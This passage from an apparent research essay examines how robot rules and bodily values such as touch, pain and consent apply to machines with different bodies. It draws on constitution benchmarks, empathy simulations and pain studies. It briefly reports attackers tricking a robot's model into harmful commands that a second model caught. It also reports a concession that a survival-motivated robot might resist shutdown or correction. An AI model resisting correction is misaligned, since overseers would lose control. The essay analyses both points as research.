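| 128 merged rules from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average in the last row. Most of the advantage over having no constitution comes from the adversary test. In the normal test, the longest constitution improved the score by only about four percentage points. Part of that gain may reflect a difference in wording, because the model without a constitution judged whether an instruction was desirable rather than whether it broke a rule. "Do no harm" alone scored 86.3% in the normal test. Most of the moral knowledge evidently came from the model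 itself, and the rules mattered mainly when something had corrupted that knowledge.

Amending raised one set of 32 rules from an average score of 68.7% to 80.6%, but lowered Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. These results all come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, and newer models may well score higher.

### Whose body do the rules describe?

The questions in ASIMOV mention many bodies. One is about a recycling robot with a gripper, and another begins "You are a human" and asks about placing a finger under something. But the reported scores don't compare how two robots with different bodies or sensors apply the same rule to the same scene. In a separate test, a second model checked commands that attackers had tricked a robot's main model into producing. The earlier research behind this test covered a self-driving car, a wheeled robot and a four-legged one. Sermanet and colleagues used only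 the car because the other two cases came without images. With the best settings, the second model caught the bad command in all seven situations.

Some correct answers depend on having a human body. In one of the questions based on injury reports, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline and the proposed action is to forget the guard. This is a bad idea because he could cut his fingers. A robot with a steel gripper could slice carrots without a guard and harm nobody, as long as no one else was using the slicer. In another question, a custodian leaves a wet corridor without putting up warning signs. A cleaning robot that did the same would be just as much at fault, because people could still slip and get hurt.

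The generated constitutions contain the same mixture. The rule "I should avoid putting my fingers in small gaps or spaces" makes sense for a child, but a gripper may be the safest way to get a spoon out of a drain. Another rule forbids the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues point out that people might want a supervisor present at all times in some places, such as a healthcare establishment, and they recommend editing a constitution for the setting where it will apply. People could also edit it for the robot's body, which would require other changes besides deleting the rules about fingers.

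A nurse would have little trouble with the rule "Do not touch people without asking." The table shows some questions it raises for a robot with a gripper, a drone, and a radar system that detects people through walls by the small movements of their breathing.

| Term | Gripper | Drone | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Touch" | Does pressing on someone through a blanket count, or moving the wheelchair they are in? | Does the draught from its rotors count? | Does detecting someone's breathing count? |
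| "People" | Is a hearing aid part of a person? | How does it recognise someone under an umbrella? | Does this include the neighbours? |
| "Asking" | Does one "yes" cover the next six hours? | Can it hear the answer over its rotors? | How can it ask someone it hasn't detected yet? |

The gripper comes closest to the case the rule was meant for. But a gripper doesn't tire, so a robot with permission to hold a patient's leg also needs a time limit, or has to keep asking for permission.

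The rule is too weak for the drone, which shouldn't touch anyone with its spinning rotors even if they agree, because the rotors can cut. The rule is also too narrow, because the drone could blow the blanket off a sleeping patient from two metres away without touching her.

The radar complies with the rule because it never touches anyone. But if the rule exists so that people can decide who has access to their bodies, they might also want a say in whether a machine next door records when they sleep. One of the generated constitutions separately requires the robot to respect people's privacy, but this leaves a similar question about what "privacy" covers, since people formed their ideas of it around eyes, ears and doors.

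Designers could instead write down the purpose of the rule: "Do not affect people's bodies, or collect information about them, without permission." This covers all three machines, but it also covers a robot whose motor slightly warms the room. General wording transfers more easily from one body to another but leaves more to interpretation than specific wording, such as a maximum force for the gripper, which has to change with the body. In a related trade-off, Sermanet and colleagues found that longer and more specific constitutions tended to hold up better in the adversary test. They attribute this to rules like "Do not exit the fenced area" requiring no judgement about what is good.

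Their amending process might help with the rewriting. A designer could describe the drone to the language model and ask for cases in which "do not touch" fails for that machine. Its answers might well include the draught and the blanket, since people have written plenty about both. People would still have to judge whether they wanted the amendments.

### Different rules for robots and people

People might agree on what a rule means for a robot and still not want the robot to follow the rule they apply to people. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) tested this in two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants read a version of the trolley dilemma in which either a human or a robot could save several people by causing the death of one.

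Participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice one person to save the others, and they blamed the robot more for doing nothing. They generally considered the sacrifice permissible for the human, but blamed a human who made it more than one who did not. Scheutz and Malle argue that such comparisons can inform the moral and legal requirements for robots that can take or save lives.

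In later studies, most people were willing to judge a robot's decision in such a dilemma and gave much the same kinds of reasons as for a human's, but the difference in blame appeared again. Whether people judge an artificial agent more or less favourably than a human depends on the decision.

These experiments measure what people say about written descriptions of extreme situations, so they are a weak guide to what patients would want from a bedside robot. But they show that judgements about human conduct can be the wrong data for a robot's rules. If a robot learned when to intervene from how people judge nurses, it could learn a standard that those same people would not apply to it. A patient might also accept a nurse's hand on his shoulder but not a robot's gripper, even if both used the same force and asked first. ASIMOV addresses part of this problem by stating who is acting in many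 of its questions, so people can take that into account when they label the answers, but a label given for a nurse can't be assumed to apply to a robot.

### How much is left to interpretation

A good deal of evidence supports the view that language has largely solved the problem. A model without any constitution agreed with people on 83.6% of the questions. Blind people can reason about the colours of objects that nobody has described to them, so words evidently convey more than a list of facts. A system also doesn't need a human body to recognise that a draught could blow a blanket away. If designers describe a machine accurately, a language model may be able to work out most of what a rule should mean for that machine.

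The opposing view is that no set of words settles how it should be applied. Sermanet and colleagues saw two examples when they connected a model with a constitution to a live camera. The model correctly rejected using a knife on a hand, but it also rejected cutting a banana, on the grounds that its constitution protected fragile items, and cutting an egg, on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. It had recognised the objects and could cite the relevant rule. The researchers consider the banana a lapse of common sense and the egg a moral question on which people disagree. Amending the constitution to allow cutting bananas would leave the same question open for pears, and they conclude that any constitution must be combined with common sense.

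Human rules are no different in this respect, which is one reason countries have courts. But people also have similar bodies. Most gaps in the nurse's instructions never cause trouble because she fills them in as the patient would, from her own experience of being cold, tired or handled roughly. A model can learn much of this from text, but Xu and colleagues' results suggest that it learns least about movement, which is involved in most of what a care robot does to a patient.

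The two views also concern different steps. People can settle in words whether a draught counts as touch, even for a machine that no one has built yet. Judging whether the gripper is pressing too hard on this patient's arm requires a reading from its force sensor, and someone has to connect that reading to the word "hard". The robot constitutions were tested mainly on the first kind of question, using scenes described in text or shown in pictures that people could also interpret. A high score on ASIMOV is therefore reasonable evidence that a model understands a rule about touching, but very little evidence that a robot with unfamiliar sensors could follow it.

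Asking for help would close some of the gap. A blind person can ask a friend about the shirt, and a robot can ask a nurse about the pressure. Sermanet and colleagues' system scores how likely each instruction is to break a rule. In one test, the score was 0% for cutting a banana and 92% for cutting the hand. A designer could have the robot consult someone whenever the score fell in between, but this would not catch errors that the robot makes with confidence. The blind participants who said that hippos have fur had made a sensible inference from what they knew about mammals, and may have seen no reason to check it.

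## Values that concern the human body

A care robot's rules include words for things that people know partly by feeling them, such as pain, warmth, fatigue and hunger. Bodily integrity, people's interest in not having their bodies cut, broken or handled without permission, belongs with these because people usually feel it when someone violates it. The robot has never felt any of this. Some researchers think a machine can't share such values unless it has a vulnerable body of its own. Others expect medical knowledge and good instruments to be enough.

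### What bodies need and people don't mention

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2022 that AI alignment research focuses too much on what people say and choose, and too little on what their bodies need. A human body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and fluid balance within narrow limits, and it has defences against cancer. The brain is unaware of most of this, which, Miller points out, is why people had to dissect corpses to learn anatomy. People can't report needs they don't know about, so a system that learned only from stated preferences would miss them.

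One of Miller's examples is a self-driving car that is about to crash. Its computer reacts within milliseconds, so the car still has time to steer, brake and fire airbags in ways that affect who gets hurt and where on the body. To do this well, it needs to know which impacts cause which injuries and who is inside, since knowing only that passengers would rather live than die isn't much help. Miller, as a professor, would want it to protect his eyes, brain and hands, while a dancer might give more weight to her knees, ankles and spine.

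The dancer in the example may not know how much force breaks a knee, which is a fact about bodies. But she knows better than anyone how much a broken knee would matter, because that depends on what she wants to do with her life.

Miller goes further and suggests that bodies have values of their own, in the sense that a thermostat has a goal. One objection is that a variable the body regulates is not a value unless someone cares about it. After a kidney transplant, the patient's immune system attacks the new kidney much as it would an infection, and she takes drugs to stop it. A robot that helped her immune system would work against her. Miller accepts that the person sometimes comes first. For example, he thinks a medical AI might honour a living will that refuses treatment even though the patient's body is still working to survive.

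The body's regulated variables are still good evidence of what people would care about if they knew more. People don't have a preferred level of potassium in their blood, but the wrong level can stop the heart. This evidence is most useful when people can't speak for themselves. Miller's examples include infants and people who are asleep or in a coma.

### The argument from vulnerability

Miller's car needs a detailed model of the human body, but it doesn't need to be concerned for its own survival. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) proposes machines whose own survival is at stake. Living things keep their internal state within the range that allows them to survive, a process called *homeostasis*. Man and Damasio regard feelings as the mental expression of how well this process is going. They think a machine that regulated itself in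 a similar way might acquire an equivalent of feelings, which would give it a way to evaluate its own behaviour.

Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that a robot concerned with its own survival could have a soft skin full of sensors, so that it could detect a cut and start a repair. Man and Damasio expect such a robot to discover its basic goals and values for itself. They also recognise that it could endanger people, so they would require it to have empathy, an "obligatory link" between its feelings and those of others. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) make the stronger claim that vulnerable, fully empathic AI is *necessary* to prevent sociopathic robots.

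In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) try to show how care could arise from having a body. They start with an agent whose sensors, actuators and policy are part of the environment, so events in it can damage them. The table gives their main terms, with examples from caring for the sick.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
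|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Some states of the world change how the agent's sensors, actuators or policy work | Steam fogs the camera |
| Terminal state | A state the agent can't leave, whatever it does | The battery burns out |
| Integrity | The agent's ability to avoid terminal states | The robot can reach its charger |
| Vulnerability | How far such changes make a terminal state more likely | With a fogged camera, the robot may fall down the stairs |
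| Empowerment | How much the agent's actions influence future states | The robot can choose among several outcomes |

Researchers usually measure empowerment in bits:

E(s) = max I(A; S′), over all ways of choosing actions in state s

I(A; S′) is how much information the action A gives about the later state S′. If the robot has four actions and each reliably leads to a different state, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a jammed gripper leaves only two distinct outcomes, its empowerment falls to 1 bit. In a terminal state its empowerment is zero, because its actions don't affect the later state.

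According to this argument, an agent that wants to survive for a long time in an unpredictable world should keep its options open, so it seeks empowerment. Other agents can widen or narrow those options, so helping them is often useful. The agent also has imperfect control over its own body, so the boundary between it and its surroundings is not sharp. It may therefore come to treat reliable partners as part of itself and protect them.

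This gives the care robot a reason to look after its engineers. Its reason to look after a dying patient, who can do nothing for its future options, is less clear. Treating partners as part of oneself doesn't obviously help either, since that depends on coordination and reliability, which a confused patient who pulls at the gripper doesn't offer. Christov-Moore and colleagues also concede that a robot motivated to persist might resist being shut down or corrected, but reply that a powerful system with no stake in the world might be more dangerous. Their paper cites several experiments by other researchers but reports none of its own.

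### An experiment with hungry agents

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) describes the most relevant of these experiments, a simulation of two agents whose energy is either high or low. If an agent's energy is high, it has a 0.1 probability of turning low at each step, and it then stays low until the agent gets food. At every step, one agent, the Possessor, either eats or passes food to the other, the Partner, which can't feed itself. The run ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps.

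The Possessor's *drive*, D, measures how far it is from its ideal state. It is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, and the Possessor earns reward by reducing it. In some versions, the researchers added half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

| Version | Sees the Partner's energy | Partner's drive added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
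| No empathy | No | No | Rarely passes food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passes food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passes food often, needed or not |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passes food mainly when the Partner needs it |

A one-step calculation with these numbers shows why. Suppose the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low. If only the Possessor's own drive counts, its D is 0.05 after eating and averages 0.35 after passing food, because its energy may fall. With half of the Partner's drive added, D is 1.55 for eating and 0.37 for passing.

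Christov-Moore and colleagues present this result as support for their account, but the helpful behaviour came from a term they wrote into the formula. The experiment also did not test an agent without needs that was rewarded only for the Partner's energy. By the same calculation, that agent would feed a hungry Partner every time, whereas the vulnerable Possessor would eat first if both were hungry, because its own drive has twice the weight.

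Another simulation is a fairer test of whether care arises from vulnerability. Both agents could move around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food, so each had a selfish reason to keep the other alive. Without the added term, they still didn't help each other. A defender could reply that each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, which may be too rare for a simple learner to see the benefit of helping. They could also reply that the argument concerns agents that plan far ahead.

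A later version, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), no longer gives the Possessor direct access to the Partner's energy. Instead, each agent displays an "expression", a list of five numbers computed from its energy. The Possessor learns to read its own expressions, then reads the Partner's in the same way. This works because both agents turn energy into expressions identically, as Yoshida and Man assume animals of the same species do. A care robot that interpreted patients by analogy with itself could not rely on this similarity. If its motors ran best in the cold, for example, it might judge that a shivering patient was doing well. Even a soft, vulnerable robot might learn little about our vulnerabilities from its own.

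### People who have never felt pain

If understanding pain requires having felt it, people who have never felt it should be bad at judging it in others. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) tested this on patients with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition present from birth. The study had twelve patients and a large control group, according to The Neurocritic's blog post *Misery and Empathy* (2006). None of the patients grimaced or pulled away from prolonged pinpricks, hard pinches, or temperatures of 0 °C and 50 °C.

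Participants rated the pain of situations described in words, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, on a scale from 1 to 10. They also judged facial expressions and watched clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar. The clips showed the accident but not the injured person's reaction.

| What participants judged | Patients compared with controls |
|---|---|
| Situations described in words | No difference |
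| Facial expressions | Very similar |
| Accidents without a visible or audible reaction | Lower and more varied pain ratings, and less distress |

The patients had evidently learned much about pain from other people, as people blind from birth learn how colour works. They did less well when they had only the event to judge from. A care robot is in the same position when a patient lies still and says nothing. If the robot made the same mistakes, its designers could correct for ratings that were too low on average, but ratings that varied too much would be harder to correct.

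Twelve patients are too few to show that the groups were equal on the first two tests. The injured people in the clips did not rate their own pain, so the study measured the patients' agreement with the controls rather than their accuracy. Patients who scored higher for emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings, while the controls showed no such link. Danziger and colleagues suggest that enough empathy can make up for the missing experience, but the sample is too small to establish this.

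In 2009, Danziger and two colleagues scanned the brains of such patients while they observed pain. The researchers expected less activity in the anterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, two regions thought to respond automatically to other people's pain, according to Shock MD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009). But *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in physicians, says that both regions responded in patients as well as controls. This seems to show that people can share a pain they have never felt. However, *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* points out that these regions may respond to anything important, and that the patients may have activated them indirectly by thinking about the other person's point of view.

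Studies of other groups don't settle the matter. According to *Pain suffering and the self*, people born without a limb still feel distress when they see that body part injured, though this distress may come from inference. Studies that temporarily numbed people have had mixed results. The hypnosis study found weaker brain responses to others' pain, but *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* gave 45 people a placebo painkiller on their right hand and found no reduction in their empathy for injured right hands. In any case, these volunteers could draw on years of ordinary pain. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* argues that intact signals from the body appear essential for effective empathy, but its results could have other explanations.

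All of these people also had human bodies and grew up among people who felt pain. Those who couldn't feel a burn could still be tired, hungry or heartbroken. The studies therefore show that a person who lacks one sensation can still judge it fairly well in others, but a robot with no human sensations would have to do more than that.

### Detecting, predicting and caring

Research on robot empathy usually distinguishes two kinds. As *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) explains, affective empathy means automatically matching another's emotion, and cognitive empathy means understanding it. For value specifications, it helps to divide understanding further, which gives three abilities:

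1. *Detecting* a bodily harm, such as noticing that a patient has a pressure sore.
2. *Predicting* how much it matters to the person, such as whether he would want someone to wake him and turn him.
3. *Caring* about it, in the sense of being moved to do something.

It is possible to have some of these abilities without the others. In the food-sharing experiment, the version with only cognitive empathy detected hunger but did nothing about it. The version with only affective empathy was motivated to help but fed the Partner at random. The patients without pain sensation could see that the gymnast had fallen but had difficulty predicting how much it hurt.

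A specification needs the second ability most, because it has to state how much each harm matters or give the system a way to find out. To apply the specification, the system must also detect the harm or ask someone who can, since anything it can't observe adds to its teaching risk. Caring is a matter of motivation, and "Keep the patient free of pain" means the same thing whether or not a robot follows it. The argument from vulnerability is mainly about caring, so even if it is correct, it doesn't show that people can't *specify* bodily values to an invulnerable machine.

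Its supporters could object that the abilities are connected. No designer can list every bodily harm in advance, and someone who cares about a patient will look for harms that nobody listed. The link between empathy and pain ratings in Danziger's patients, if it is real, also suggests that caring can improve prediction. This is a good reason to build a robot that keeps looking for unlisted harms, but the robot wouldn't have to be vulnerable itself. Its designers could reward it for the patient's overall condition instead of for items on a list, if they could measure that condition.

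### What instruments can and can't replace

People often deal competently with bodily states they have never experienced. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, Marco Loggia of the Martinos Center for Biomedical Imaging asks how a man can understand menstrual pain, or how anyone can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail. Male doctors treat menstrual pain and vets treat dogs by relying on examinations, knowledge of what usually hurts, and what their patients say or how they behave.

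Instruments often detect damage better than feeling does. High blood pressure, for example, usually causes no sensation. In another of Miller's examples, a woman practising jiu-jitsu tells her robot sparring partner to come at her as hard as it can. She doesn't mean it literally, and probably couldn't say how much force her elbow can take. Her words alone would mislead the robot, so it needs a biomechanical model of her joints.

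Instruments are less help in predicting how much a state matters.

| Value | What instruments can measure | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Injuries, heart rate, facial movements | How bad it is, especially without a visible cause |
| Warmth | Skin and core temperature | Whether this person feels cold |
| Fatigue | Hours of sleep, muscle strength | Whether she wants to rest or go on |
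| Hunger | Blood sugar, time since the last meal | Whether he feels like eating |
| Bodily integrity | Contact, cuts, broken bones | Whether the person agreed |

Bodily integrity differs from the other values because its main difficulty is consent rather than sensation. A camera can measure an incision to a fraction of a millimetre, but the incision, like washing a patient, looks the same with or without consent. A surgeon who removes an organ from an anaesthetised patient without permission seriously wrongs that patient, even if the patient wakes without pain.

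Better sensors would help a system recognize pain, but they depend on people's reports. A program that estimates pain from faces learns from labeled examples, and the labels come either from the people in pain or from observers who are guessing. The program can be useful for patients who can't speak. But if it disagrees with a patient who says his leg hurts, usually no other instrument can show that he is wrong.

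The person's own report is therefore the only real measure of some things, such as a headache or an itch that causes no visible change, how much cold or tiredness someone will put up with, and whether less pain is worth being too drowsy to talk to visitors. A human nurse has to ask about these things too, because she can't feel the patient's pain any more than a robot can. But her own bodily experience gives her a reasonable first guess when nobody has told her anything, and the accident clips suggest that people without that experience tend to guess too low.

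Patients' reports of pain are not always accurate or available. A patient may hide his pain to avoid being a burden, and someone with advanced dementia may be unable to describe it. Carers then have to rely on behaviour, relatives, and anything the patient said earlier. If a patient can still speak, the robot could ask him before he goes to sleep how bad the pain would have to be for him to want the nurse, and whether he would mind being woken to check.
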